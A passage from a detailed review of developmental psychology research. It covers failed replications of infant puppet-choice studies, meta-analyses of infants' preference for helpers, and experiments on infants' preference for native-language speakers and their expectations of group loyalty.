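To test the first possibility, they staged a fake food choice. The parent and two experimenters closed their eyes while a third experimenter made rustling noises, offered the infant nothing, circled "graham crackers" on a data sheet, and then showed the sheet to the parent. If parents steer infants toward the puppet whose taste seems to match the infant's, these infants should have chosen the one that liked crackers, but only three of ten did. If steering raised the rate to even 65%, three or fewer infants would choose that puppet less than 3% of the time.

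The second experiment used text from the Yale website. Infants whose parents read it before the first choice mostly picked the dissimilar puppet, so the text did not help reproduce the original preference.

Most of the parents could not have steered their infants correctly. When asked afterwards which puppet had liked the food their infant picked, 8 of the 24 parents in the second experiment answered correctly, 6 named the wrong puppet and 10 said they did not know. Parents at Yale may have found the show easier to follow, because in Mahajan and Wynn's video the puppeteer names the foods. In their published description, which Cruz-Khalili and colleagues followed, the puppets only say "I like that" or "I don't like that". Naming the foods could have helped the parents, the infants or both see the match.

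So these experiments make parental steering a less likely source of the 84%, though they can't exclude it.

### Unfamiliar foods and living rooms

Many of the infants may not have had a settled food preference that a puppet could share. Of the 24 parents in the second experiment, 19 said that their infant rarely or never ate graham crackers, and 13 said the same of green beans. The infants in that experiment split evenly between the two foods. In the first experiment, 13 of 20 picked the beans, compared with only a quarter of the infants in Mahajan and Wynn's study.

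Cruz-Khalili and colleagues present this as a problem for the whole method, but it is at least as much a problem for their own replication. If the infants in California chose foods almost at random while those at Yale mostly chose the crackers, more of the Yale infants probably had a real preference that a puppet could share. The beans also differed between the studies. To avoid decay, the Californian team replaced canned green beans with dehydrated ones after five infants, and this may have made the two foods seem more alike.

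The setting also differed. Mahajan and Wynn tested every infant in one laboratory, but Cruz-Khalili and colleagues tested many at home, including 22 of the 24 in their second experiment. Their percentages for the first experiment work out to 6 of 8 infants choosing the similar puppet in the laboratory and 5 of 12 at home. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. But babies might follow a puppet show less well at home, which would matter for the closest repeat of the 84% condition, because nearly all the infants were tested there.

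A better repeat would let infants taste both foods several times before the show and include only those with a steady favourite. It would also use puppets that look nothing like each other.

### ManyBabies 4

The largest attempt to repeat a puppet-choice result tested infants' choice between the helper and the hinderer. It was the fourth project of ManyBabies, a collaboration in which laboratories run the same infant experiment and pool their results. Hamlin helped to lead the project, which was published as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). It involved 37 laboratories on five continents and infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, a range that includes both ages in the 2007 experiment. The researchers registered their plan in advance and showed every infant standardised videos of the hill show. Each infant then chose between the two characters.

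The laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567. In the social version, one character helped a climber up the hill and another hindered it, and 49.34% of the infants preferred the helper. In the non-social version, one character pushed an inanimate object up the hill and the other pushed it down, and 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

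The non-social version, like the eyeless block in 2007, controlled for a simple liking for upward motion, but infants showed no preference in the social version. If at least half of the analysed infants saw the social version, the margin of error on its result is about six percentage points either way, so the true rate of choosing the helper in these videos is probably no higher than 55%. In 2007, 26 of 28 infants (93%) chose the helper.

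The team concluded that its results are evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill show, and that the preference is weaker than earlier studies estimated, does not exist, or develops later.

ManyBabies 4 tested whether infants like helpers. It did not test whether they favour harm to anyone or like those who are similar to them, since none of the characters shared or rejected an infant's tastes. It therefore affects the food and harm studies only indirectly, through their shared method. Because hundreds of babies split evenly between helper and hinderer in a version that experts designed together, other striking results from small groups deserve less confidence until someone repeats them.

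### Two repeats in Budapest

Researchers at Central European University in Budapest had already failed to find a preference for helpers in three samples. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) used the show in which one puppet helps a character open a box and another slams the lid. In the original study, 12 of 16 nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, compared with 15 of 24 in Budapest. The team then asked Hamlin for advice, added soft background music, put animal stickers on the stage curtain and followed her detailed script for offering the puppets. New experimenters ran this second attempt. Of the 24 infants, 12 chose the helper and 17 reached to the right.

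Salvadori and colleagues calculated that the two samples together had a 96% chance of detecting a preference as large as the original 75%. Across both samples, 27 of 48 infants (56%) chose the helper, which fits poorly with a true rate of 75%. The result would not be unusual if the true rate were 64%, because about one in six samples of that size would then have 27 or fewer infants choosing the helper.

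Hamlin was more closely involved in the next attempt, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), in which Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used Woo and Hamlin's animated films of the hill show. They sent Hamlin recordings of a pilot with 24 infants, adjusted their procedure in response, and began the experiment only after Hamlin had confirmed that it was close enough to the original. Sixteen of 32 infants chose the helper. That result is nearly four times as likely if infants have no preference as if 64% of them favour the helper, which is moderate evidence for no preference with these films at this age.

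Schlingloff and colleagues checked several possible reasons why the infants showed no preference for the helper. The infants looked equally long at helping and hindering. They may not have watched long enough to learn who did what, since their attention fell by only 22% over the six films, and Hamlin usually waits for a 50% drop. But infants whose attention fell further were no more likely to choose the helper.

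### One group of laboratories

Combining many studies gives a better estimate than counting successes and failures. *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) pooled 61 results from 1,244 children aged up to 32 months. The well-behaved characters in these studies included helpers and fair distributors, and an estimated 68% of children choose such a character over one that behaved badly. The average was 70% in published studies and 64% in unpublished ones.

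Hamlin and her collaborators produced 30 of the 61 results, and Schlingloff and colleagues report that these tended to show larger effects than results from independent laboratories. Hamlin's team may be better at running the task. Salvadori and colleagues note that members of a laboratory may share important details by word of mouth that don't appear in the published methods. Something in how the team ran or reported its studies may also have exaggerated the effect.

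Small samples can exaggerate an effect without any misconduct. Suppose the true rate of choosing the helper is 64% and many teams test 16 infants each. Under the one-tailed test that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom used in 2007, a result is significant only if at least 12 of the 16 choose the helper. Only about a quarter of the teams will get such a result. If only those teams publish, every published study will report 75% or more, and readers will think the preference is much stronger than it is. Margoni and Surian found that the results of experiments with exactly 16 infants looked as though some failures were missing.

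Hamlin has disclosed her own failures, however. Two of the three unpublished studies that Margoni and Surian list as finding no preference for helpers came from her laboratory. When Woo and Hamlin tried the animated films that they later gave to Schlingloff and colleagues, 23 of 32 older infants chose the helper, but only 21 of 32 eight-month-olds and 15 of 32 ten-month-olds did. The overall rate was 61%, much closer to what other laboratories have found.

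*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a larger analysis written partly in response to the multi-laboratory failure, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants. It puts the preference at 64%, with a range of uncertainty from 61% to 68%. It found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but larger studies reported smaller effects. If the larger studies are more accurate, the true figure is below 64%.

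A preference of 64% is real but small. A laboratory would need about 100 infants in a single condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the experiments on both sides of this dispute had between 12 and 32 infants.

### Replies from the defenders

Researchers who believe that infants evaluate others have suggested specific reasons why the repeats might have failed. Hamlin told Salvadori and colleagues that in the original box show, the thwarted puppet jumped off the box about a second after the slam, paused on the ground and only then put its head down, as if giving up in disappointment. In Budapest these movements followed the slam more quickly, and infants may have thought that the slam knocked the puppet over. Such details could matter, because infants' choices in the hill show seem to depend on where the climber's eyes point. But Hamlin's team had not previously said that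 this timing was necessary, and almost any result can easily be defended in this way after a repeat fails.

Age might explain the Schlingloff result, because the infants in that study were months older than those in the 2007 study. Age can't explain the ManyBabies 4 result, because that study tested infants of the original ages.

Video is a more plausible explanation for the failed replications. ManyBabies 4 and Schlingloff and colleagues both used films, while the infants in the 2007 study watched wooden characters move in front of them. Margoni and Surian found no difference between live and filmed shows, but the larger analysis found that the mode of presentation mattered. However, Woo and colleagues found a clear preference for helpers when they showed infants filmed puppets over a video call. Film therefore doesn't by itself prevent infants from showing the preference, at least when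 researchers measure where infants look rather than where they reach.

That success was also narrow. In two further experiments, Woo and colleagues had some of the rabbits act out of character in one of five shows. When the inconsistent act came last, infants preferred the more helpful rabbit in only one of the planned analyses, and when it came first, they showed no preference. If these infants were judging character, a single inconsistent act was enough to disrupt their judgment.

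The most general reply, made by the psychologist Michael Frank in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), is that the project tested many babies but used only one set of videos. Frank took part in the project. In other large joint studies, results have varied little between populations but a great deal between procedures. The videos may have been too fast for infants to follow. Frank thinks both this explanation and a false positive in 2007 remain possible.

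He concedes that blaming the videos is not a very positive conclusion, because "lots of experts in the field sat around" designing a test for the effect and still failed to produce it. If a preference appears only under conditions that specialists can't specify in advance, it is hard to argue that the preference guides how babies respond to people in daily life, where no experimenter controls the speed of events or the direction of a gaze.

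One simple version of the argument about unsuitable videos, that the infants failed to take in the show, has little support so far. If it were right, infants who watched until they lost interest should have chosen the helper more often than the others. A published *Correction* (2025) to the ManyBabies 4 article reports no clear difference between the two groups, although the evidence that they did not differ is very weak.

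### The harm study remains unrepeated by these teams

Cruz-Khalili and colleagues, ManyBabies 4 and the researchers in Budapest did not repeat the 2013 experiments in which infants favoured a dog that stole from a rabbit whose tastes differed from their own. In 2015, Salvadori and colleagues listed those experiments among the results that came from a single group of researchers.

Failures to repeat the results with the hill and the box don't apply directly to the 2013 experiments, which used a ball that one dog returned and the other took away. In Margoni and Surian's analysis, as Schlingloff and colleagues report it, 77% of infants preferred characters that gave over characters that took, while 63% preferred helpers over hinderers. Scola and colleagues, an independent team, also found that children over one year old preferred the helper in the ball show. The stealing dog is therefore one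 of the better choices for showing infants a wrong act.

Another advantage of the 2013 design is that side habits could not have produced its main result, a reversal in infants' choices between the similar and the dissimilar rabbit. These habits would pull both groups toward an even split, which could only shrink the difference between them.

The harm experiments depend on infants preferring a puppet that shares their taste in food, the result that Cruz-Khalili and colleagues failed to reproduce. Infants can favour a dog that harms a rabbit with different tastes only if they notice the difference in taste and care about it. If a shared liking for crackers does not affect which puppet an infant reaches for, it is hard to see how it could determine which of two dogs the infant prefers after a second show with new characters. The harm task is more demanding for infants than the food task, yet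 the reported effect is about as strong.

A convincing repeat would need about 45 infants in each condition, compared with at most 16 in the original experiment. That would give a laboratory an 80% chance of detecting a much weaker reversal than the one reported in 2013, assuming that 65% of infants choose the helper when the rabbit is similar and 35% do when it is dissimilar.

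## Looking, toy and food studies of language and accent

Experiments on language avoid some weaknesses of the puppet shows. The infants see real people on film, and researchers can ask parents which language the family speaks instead of inferring what an infant likes from a single choice between bowls. Much of this work builds on experiments in Boston and Paris that Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke reported in *The native language of social cognition* (2007). They open the paper with the biblical massacre of 42,000 people who could not pronounce "shibboleth", and suggest that conflicts between language groups may have roots in infancy.

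### Looking at a silent face

In the central experiment, 24 six-month-olds from English-speaking families watched alternating films of two women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. Both women then appeared side by side, smiling and silent. The infants spent 61% of their looking time on the woman who had spoken English, and 19 of the 24 looked longer at her. If infants had no preference, 19 or more would do so in about 1 in 300 such experiments.

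The silence during the test matters because infants like the sound of their own language and might look toward English speech only to enjoy it. The infants watched both women almost continuously during the films, so neither face was more familiar by the time of the test. Both women were bilingual, and each spoke English to some infants and Spanish to others, so a prettier face would have favored both languages equally.

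Kinzler and colleagues also tested whether infants prefer any picture paired with normal speech. They showed 22 infants one woman whose English played forwards and another whose English played backwards. In the silent test, infants again gave 61% of their looking time to the woman with normal speech. Another 24 infants heard the same recordings while coloured shapes moved on the screen. They gave 51% of their looking time to the shape paired with normal speech, and exactly half of them preferred it. The researchers did not repeat this control with English and Spanish. But if infants did not prefer a shape paired with normal speech over one paired with backwards speech, they probably would not prefer a shape paired with English over one paired with another human language.

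A six-month-old has heard a great deal of English but does not speak any language, so it does not share English with the woman on the screen in the way that an infant who likes crackers shares that taste with a puppet. The result is therefore better evidence for a preference for the familiar than for a preference for similar others.

A preference for English itself cannot be innate either. Kinzler and colleagues acknowledge that experience must shape the preference, because children have to learn their native language. Infants might instead inherit a rule, such as favouring people who sound like the ones they have heard most. Even that rule may not affect every response to faces from birth. *Cues for Early Social Skills* found that newborns recognised a talking face better when the person had spoken to them with a direct gaze, and that it made no difference whether the person spoke the family's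 language.

### A weaker result for accent

Kinzler and colleagues tested accent by showing 24 infants, aged five to six months, two women speaking the infants' own language, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. Half the infants lived in Paris and half in Boston. Both groups saw the same two women, so the one with the native accent in Paris had the foreign accent in Boston. In the silent test, infants gave 56.5% of their looking time to the native speaker, and 18 of the 24 looked longer at her.

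That percentage is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives a p value of about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had some reason to predict the direction, since they had already found a preference for native speakers. But infants sometimes look longer at what is new, so they could plausibly have preferred the foreign accent. The English and Spanish result, which the researchers also tested one-tailed, would be significant on either test.

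Counting infants instead of averaging their looking times makes the accent result look stronger, because a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But this is one experiment with 24 infants and a small effect. It is weak evidence for treating discrimination by accent as an established trait of babies, as Wynn and colleagues do when they argue against the idea that early kindness is indiscriminate.

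The evidence for older children is clearer, although the groups were tiny. Eight five-year-olds in Boston saw photographs of pairs of children, heard one voice with an American accent and one with a French accent, and chose whom they would like as a friend. They favoured the American accent as strongly as eight other children favoured English over French. Another eight children correctly answered 87% of questions about the French-accented speech, so the preference probably did not come from failing to understand it.

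### Toys, food and presents

Kinzler and colleagues gave ten-month-olds a chance to take a toy, because looking longer at someone is very different from choosing to interact with them. Sixteen infants in Paris and 16 in Boston watched the same films of a French speaker and an English speaker. After each woman had spoken, both silently held up identical plush animals, smiled, and lowered them as if handing them to the baby. Two real toys then swung up from behind the table, as though they had come out of the screen.

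Over four trials, infants in Paris took more toys from the French speaker and infants in Boston took more from the English speaker. A general liking for one of the women could not produce opposite results in the two cities, but it could affect the size of each result. The same researchers later reported that children in both countries slightly favoured the French speaker. That would make the preference for the infants' own language look larger in Paris and smaller in Boston, and the result was stronger in Paris.

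Infants might take a toy because they want to interact with the person offering it, or because her approval makes the toy itself more attractive. To separate these explanations, Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke (2012), in *'Native' Objects and Collaborators*, had two women hold different toys, a frog and a cow, without offering them to the infant. Matching toys lay on a table out of reach until an experimenter pushed the high chair forward along a track. Of 16 ten-month-olds in Boston, 11 reached more often for the kind of toy the English speaker had held, one reached more often for the other, and four reached equally often for both. The infants did not reach on every trial, but about 64% of their reaches were for the toy that matched the English speaker's.

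Infants' food choices follow the same pattern. According to Zero to Three's *Early Origins of Identity*, 12-month-olds in a 2009 study by Shutts, Kinzler and colleagues, *Social Information Guides Infants' Selection of Foods*, saw a native speaker eat one food and a foreign speaker eat another, then copied the native speaker's choice. Since infants in the crackers and green beans experiment also found a puppet more attractive when it shared their taste in food, language and food may both help infants identify people whose habits are worth adopting.

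The 2012 experiments also tested whether older children would give something up. Thirty-two children aged two and a half, half in Boston and half in Paris, took part. Each child received a "present" to put in one of two boxes. The present then appeared on the screen in front of the woman whose box the child had chosen, and she smiled. About two thirds of the presents went to the native speaker. In separate trials the women offered toys, and children took more of them from the native speaker, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some children's comments suggested they doubted that the toys really came out of the screen.

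A child might give to someone only because that person had offered them a toy earlier. Kinzler and colleagues therefore looked at the 16 children who gave before anyone had offered them anything, and 12 of them gave to the native speaker. The researchers report this result as significant, but it is significant only on a one-tailed test (two-tailed p = 0.08). The full set of giving trials is better evidence, and its result does not depend on the choice of test.

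### Liking the familiar or disliking the foreign

An infant who takes the English speaker's toy may like her, be wary of the French speaker, or both. All these choices have this ambiguity, which the neutral puppet was meant to resolve.

Pun, Ferera and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of infants' social group evaluations*, tried to measure liking and disliking separately. The team included Hamlin, who had led the harm study. They measured how quickly infants got bored by showing each infant the same kind of material repeatedly and counting the trials until its looking time fell to half the starting level. Infants generally get bored sooner with things that are easy to process, and the team reasoned that two good things, or two bad things, are easier to process together than a good thing and a bad one.

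In the first of six experiments, 96 infants between 6 and 12 months old watched a puppet that spoke English or French and then either returned another puppet's dropped ball or ran off with it. The harm study used a similar ball show, but here the familiar or unfamiliar character was the one who helped or stole. In other experiments, mostly with infants about a year old, films of a speaking puppet alternated with pictures. None of the infants in the French conditions had been exposed to French at home.

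The table gives the average number of trials before infants lost interest.

| What infants saw with the speaker | English speaker | French speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the ball | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Fruit | 12.1 | 19.7 |
| Smiling faces | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| Stealing the ball | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Spiders | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| Broken toys and dishes | 17.3 | 16.9 |

Infants lost interest in the English speaker reliably sooner than in the French speaker when the accompanying act or picture was pleasant, but the language made no reliable difference when the act or picture was unpleasant. Pun and colleagues conclude that infants like speakers of a familiar language but do not dislike speakers of an unfamiliar one.

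The researchers tested two objections. The first was that the method might be unable to detect anything negative, so they showed 72 infants only pictures. Infants tired of spiders and broken objects after 10.0 trials, and of fruit and broken objects after 13.7, which suggests they grouped the two unpleasant kinds of picture together. The second objection was that infants might tire sooner of familiar things. But when the puppets alternated with familiar vehicles or strange machine parts, neither the language nor the type of object had a reliable effect.

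A mild dislike of French speakers is still possible. Infants tired somewhat sooner when French speakers were paired with stealing rather than returning, and with spiders rather than fruit. Neither difference is significant alone (the p values are 0.11 and 0.07), and Pun and colleagues treat them as trends. But only these two experiments made that comparison directly, and both differences point toward dislike. Combining them by a standard method gives a p value of about 0.02. In the experiment with fruit and spiders, the team also lost 76 infants and analysed 96. The 76 included 33 who never got bored within the limit of 30 trials. They would have had the highest counts, so leaving them out could have distorted the averages.

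Even so, infants' liking for English speakers appeared with three kinds of pleasant material, while the evidence that they dislike French speakers is marginal. By contrast, 14-month-olds favoured a dog that stole from a rabbit whose tastes differed from their own. Age does not obviously explain the difference, since the picture experiments included infants of up to 16 months. One possible reason is that the rabbit had said "yuck" to the food the infant picked, whereas the French speakers had not rejected anything. Another possibility is that the finding about the dog is wrong.

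The two designs also measured different things. Pun and colleagues tested how infants evaluate a foreign speaker, while the harm study tested whom infants favour after someone is robbed. An infant could feel neutral about a French speaker and still care less when she loses her ball. The language studies are consistent with infants giving unfamiliar people a smaller positive welfare weight, or zero. They give little reason to suppose a negative weight, although none of them showed infants a foreign speaker being harmed.

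### Native speakers as better teachers

Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2016), in *Infants' preferences for native speakers are associated with an expectation of information*, propose that infants seek out native speakers because they expect to learn more from them, a reason that has little to do with affection or groups. A person who speaks the local language probably also knows the local names for things, what people eat and how they use tools. Begus and colleagues cite the finding that infants favour those who share their taste but not those with a matching assigned mitten, since only the taste can reveal a shared culture.

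The team used scalp electrodes to record theta activity, a slow brain rhythm of 3 to 5 cycles per second in infants. In adults, this rhythm strengthens just before they see material they expect to memorise, and a stronger rhythm predicts better recall. The team first tested whether it also strengthens when babies expect information. In Study 1, 31 infants aged 11 months watched two women with familiar objects. In one version, one woman named the objects while the other pointed and said "Oooh". In another, one woman showed what the objects did while the other only handled them. Each woman then appeared alone behind a new object, and the team measured theta activity before she did anything with it. The rhythm was stronger when infants faced the informative woman.

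In Study 2, one woman named the objects in English and the other in Spanish. Fourteen infants from English-only homes showed stronger theta activity while waiting for the English speaker. Because the difference appeared before she said anything about the new object, Begus and colleagues infer that the infants were preparing to learn more from her.

The location of the effect complicates the findings, because the clear difference was at the front of the head in Study 1 but only at the sides in Study 2. Begus and colleagues reexamined Study 1 and found hints that expecting names affects the sides and expecting functions affects the front. But no reliable difference of this kind appeared when all the experiments were analysed together, and they advise caution. The result at the sides would survive a correction for testing two regions, but it comes from only 14 infants.

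Interpreting the theta rhythm is a harder problem. Begus and colleagues mention earlier studies in which infants' theta activity also rose when adults used baby talk and when infants were waiting for something social to happen. Infants might produce the same signal simply because they like the English speaker and so watch her more keenly. They could also both like her and expect to learn from her, and either could lead to the other.

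Behavioural studies give the idea some further support. In *Infants' Selectively Pay Attention to the Information They Receive* (2016), a native speaker and a foreign speaker each presented an unfamiliar object. Infants looked equally long at the two objects while they were being presented, but when both objects later appeared without the speakers, infants looked longer at the native speaker's. Both 12-month-olds and 5-month-olds showed this effect. However, when one of these objects appeared beside a new one, infants looked longer at the new one, which suggests that they were drawn to what they knew less well. They could therefore have looked longer at the native speaker's object because they had learned less about it.

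Colomer, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Infants' Preferential Looking Toward Native Language Speakers*, found that infants' preference for native speakers changed with age. At five months, infants looked longer at a native speaker, as in the 2007 study. At nine months, they showed no preference between still faces, but they looked more at the native speaker when the two speakers grasped and lifted a toy. A general preference for her face would not explain that timing. Colomer and colleagues suggest that a simple preference for the familiar may develop into a more strategic search for information.

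The information account explains choices of toys and food well, since a native speaker's choice of food is a good guide to what is safe and normal to eat. It explains giving less well, because a child learns nothing from handing over a present, unless the child hopes to start a relationship with someone worth learning from. In *Preliminary Evidence that Infants and Children Use Accents to Inform Relational Expectations*, Lopez Flores, Steele and colleagues (2025) say the cause of infants' behaviour in these studies is debated.

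An experiment could test whether infants prefer native speakers for information or for familiar company by making the native speaker useless as a source of information. She could, for instance, give familiar objects the wrong names while a foreign speaker shows how new toys work. If infants switched to the foreign speaker, their preference would be working like a prior about who is worth learning from. If they stayed with the native speaker, it would look more like a reward for familiar company. In 2012, Kinzler and colleagues raised the question of how infants weigh a person's group against their competence, but their experiments did not test it.

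### Do infants remember who spoke which language?

The faces in the 2007 looking test were silent, so the result requires infants to have made some link between a face and a language. Marcet, Birulés and colleagues (2024) examined how strong that link is in *Who spoke that language?*. They tested 156 infants aged 4, 6 and 10 months in Catalonia who were growing up with Spanish, Catalan or both. The infants watched one woman speak Spanish and another speak Catalan, then saw both faces in silence for eight seconds.

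The four-month-olds spent 55% of their time looking at the woman who had used the language they heard most at home, and 39% looking at the other. Six-month-olds, the group closest in age to those in the 2007 experiment, showed no reliable preference. Ten-month-olds favoured the woman who had used the less familiar language by 53% to 40% in the first half of the trial, but they showed no reliable preference over the whole trial, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

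The six-month-olds' result is not a straightforward failure to replicate the 2007 finding, because Spanish and Catalan sound much more alike than Spanish and English, and even the infants with one home language had probably heard some of the other outside the home. Colomer and colleagues did find the preference at about the age tested in 2007.

The result at ten months fits less well with the idea that looking shows liking. If it does, the ten-month-olds in Catalonia liked the less familiar speaker better, at the age when infants in Boston and Paris reached for the native speaker's toys. More likely, young infants look at what is familiar and older ones begin to explore what is new, a shift that researchers have also seen with faces. The toy choices are therefore better evidence that infants feel warmly toward native speakers than the 61% figure is.

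Marcet and colleagues then showed the two faces again while a recording played in Spanish or Catalan. An infant who remembered who had spoken which language should look at the matching face. No age group did so consistently, and six-month-olds with two home languages looked longer at the wrong face in the first half of these trials. Infants can apparently respond to a woman as familiar without remembering which language she spoke.

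Potter and Lew-Williams (2025), in *Infants Do Not Reliably Track When Bilingual Speakers Switch Languages*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Infants heard a man and a woman, one always speaking English and the other Arabic, until their attention fell by half or they reached a limit of 15 trials. The speakers then swapped languages in some trials. Infants who had learned which voice went with which language should have found the swap interesting and looked longer at the screen during those trials.

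Four groups of 20 infants took part.

| Infants | Looking time, same pairing | Looking time, swapped pairing | Infants looking longer at the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, English only | 4.9 s | 5.5 s | 11 of 20 |
| 7 months, English only | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 12 of 20 |
| 10 months, English only, with film and photograph of the speakers | 6.7 s | 7.5 s | 10 of 20 |
| 10 months, two languages | 4.9 s | 5.4 s | 12 of 20 |

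Every group looked slightly longer at the swap, but the difference was not significant in any group or in all 80 infants combined. A small effect is possible, but a sample of 80 would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the 2007 preference for the English speaker, relative to how much infants vary. Potter and Lew-Williams also describe an earlier series by Schott and colleagues, who found no reliable sign that Canadian infants of 5, 12 or 18 months noticed when speakers swapped English and French.

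These failures also have limits. Potter and Lew-Williams had to exclude 46% of the infants they tested, most often because the infants never got bored enough to move on to the swap. Three of the four experiments used only voices and a moving checkerboard, with no faces. Infants may also have noticed the swap without looking longer. Potter and Lew-Williams claim only that infants do not readily learn who speaks what, not that they are incapable of it.

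None of this contradicts what Kinzler and colleagues observed in 2007. The infants in that study needed only a brief impression that one woman was more familiar, which lasted until the silent test. In the toy experiment, the women spoke again before every offer. To detect a swap, an infant must also connect each person with a particular language and expect that connection to hold.

The newer results weaken the larger claim that infants were favouring members of their language group. That claim requires infants to regard speaking English, for example, as a lasting fact about a person. Infants who heard a man speak only English for several trials showed no reliable reaction when he switched to Arabic, so there is little sign that they saw his language this way. Begus and colleagues have the same reservation about the infants in their own study, who may have told the two women apart by language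 without recognising that social groups exist.

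## Studies of what infants expect group members to do

An infant who looks longer at someone who speaks its language may only find that person familiar. To find out whether infants think in terms of social groups, researchers have used violation-of-expectation tests, in which the infant usually watches groups it does not belong to.

These tests measure what infants expect others to do, not what infants approve of or would do themselves. An infant may have noticed that members of a group help each other without having a view on whether they should. Finding that infants expect favouritism therefore doesn't show that they are parochial.

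"Expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand", so the two are easy to confuse. A parent who expects a teenager home by ten may be demanding it while predicting midnight. Researchers in this field often describe infants' expectations as moral principles, which suggests a demand, but infants could also look longer because a prediction failed. To establish that infants are making a demand, researchers would have to show that they also think less of someone who lets her group down, for instance by having infants choose between her and a loyal member.

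### Groups marked by a name

Adults favour members of even a minimal group. Jin and Baillargeon (2017), in *Infants possess an abstract expectation of ingroup support*, propose that this comes partly from an early expectation that group members support one another. They showed 17-month-olds two unfamiliar women. Made-up labels placed the women in the same group or in different groups, or left their groups unspecified. One woman then needed help to reach a goal, and the other either helped or chose not to.

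When the women belonged to the same group, infants looked longer if the second woman ignored the first than if she helped. When they belonged to different groups, or to no stated group, infants looked equally long at both events. Since the labels were arbitrary, the infants must have relied on group membership itself, which the food and language experiments could not show. Jin and Baillargeon conclude from the equal looking times that infants see help between members of different groups as optional. The experiments included no harmful act, so they could not show whether infants expect groups to be hostile to each other.

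An arbitrary mark had less effect in Wynn's mitten experiment, where infants did not favour a puppet that had been given a mitten matching their own. The difference may arise because a spoken label is a stronger cue than a mitten, or because Wynn's infants had to choose a puppet while Jin and Baillargeon's only had to watch. But it is also consistent with infants expecting loyalty within an arbitrary group without feeling any themselves.

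Infants also expect group members to act alike. *20-month-olds Use Social Categories to Make Inductive Inferences about Agents' Preferences* (Pronovost and Scott, 2021) describes an experiment by Powell and Spelke in which 12-month-olds watched two groups of three animated shapes. Each group first moved in synchrony. Then two members of one group jumped, and two members of the other slid. Infants looked longer when the last member of a group acted like the other group than when it acted like its own. They showed no such expectation if the shapes were inanimate or had not moved together at the start.

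In that experiment the rest of the group was always present, so infants might have expected the last shape to copy its companions only while they were there. Pronovost and Scott removed the companions and introduced 72 infants to "Topids", who wore pink turtlenecks and yellow visors, and "Brinkos", who wore plaid shirts and propeller hats. A Topid chose between two foods three times and picked the same one each time. Then a second woman came in alone and chose. Infants expected her to share the first woman's taste if she was a Topid and had no expectation if she was a Brinko. The same actress played both parts, so infants were not just responding to her face.

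Pronovost and Scott's result is especially useful because it comes from a different laboratory. Renée Baillargeon of the University of Illinois helped produce much of the other evidence on what infants expect within groups, including the looking-time studies of loyalty described next.

### Loyalty, fairness and private taste

Infants usually expect people to share things equally, but equal sharing can conflict with supporting one's group. Bian, Sloane and Baillargeon tested what infants expect in such conflicts, according to Stanford University's *When resources are limited, infants will favor group loyalty over fairness* (2018). Infants aged about one and a half watched a monkey or giraffe puppet present a tray of identical cookies to two other puppets, one monkey and one giraffe. When there were more cookies than puppets, infants expected equal shares. When there were just enough for the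 distributor's own group, they expected that group to get them all, and they noticed if the outsider received any. Two-and-a-half-year-olds responded similarly to toys, expecting fairness when there were as many toys as puppets and favouritism when there were fewer.

These children seem to have expected a distributor to put its own group first, but not to be spiteful towards outsiders. Their looking times fit a distributor that gives outsiders' welfare a smaller but positive weight, and so shares with them once its own group's needs are met. A distributor that gave outsiders' welfare a negative weight would withhold cookies from them even when there were plenty.

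Slightly older children behave in a similar way themselves. Lee, Esposito and Setoh (2018), in *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited*, asked two- to four-year-olds in Singapore to divide toys between two puppets. Coloured stickers marked one puppet as a member of the child's group and the other as an outsider. In one experiment, a third identical toy made an even split impossible. Children favoured their own group when resources were limited. By preschool age, then, children's behaviour matches the expectation, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Children could learn both by watching how people around them share.

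Infants' expectations about groups extend to punishment. Ting, He and Baillargeon (2019) found that infants and toddlers expect people to withhold help from someone who has harmed a member of their group. In their experiments, a bystander watched a wrongdoer steal a toy, and the wrongdoer later needed help. When the victim belonged to the bystander's group, children looked longer if the bystander helped the wrongdoer. This finding is closer to the 2013 harm study than the cookie experiments are, because the children expected someone to be treated worse out of group loyalty. But they expected the bystander only to refuse help, and to do so because the wrongdoer had stolen something, not merely because she was different.

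Stavans and Baillargeon found that 17-month-olds expect a leader to step in when one member of a group wrongs another, but do not expect this of other members (University of Illinois, *Psychologists shed light on how young children understand power dynamics*, 2019). So infants seem to have some idea of order within a group as well as support between its members.

In *Study finds 2-year-olds already expect ingroup loyalty to trump personal preferences* (2026), Steimer describes three experiments by Bian and Baillargeon. Two-year-olds watched three women, with novel labels showing that two belonged to the same group and the third was an outsider. One group member endorsed one toy, and the outsider endorsed another. When the other group member was alone, she showed that she preferred the outsider's toy. She then chose between the toys in public.

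Toddlers expected the woman to take her own group's toy when the outsider was present, even if the other member of her group had left, but to take the toy she liked when the outsider had gone. Toddlers can therefore expect a person to show loyalty to her group against her own wishes, and they seem to see this as something people do in front of outsiders. This is a more sophisticated idea than a general preference for one's own kind.

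Bian told Steimer that it is unclear whether children are born with this understanding or develop it from their first two years of experience. She and Baillargeon also want to find out whether it predicts how much people later favour their own group or think badly of others. The loyalty studies so far show that very young children understand partiality, but do not establish how partial the children themselves are.

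### Who is likely to share a taste

The cracker and green bean experiments assume that infants infer something about a person from her taste in food. Liberman, Woodward and colleagues (2016), in *Early emerging system for reasoning about the social nature of food*, tested what infants might infer. Infants watched a woman eat from one of two bowls and say that she liked the food. A second woman then tried both foods in turn and disliked each. She disagreed with the first woman when she disliked the food that woman had chosen, but not when she disliked the other food, which the first woman hadn't tried.

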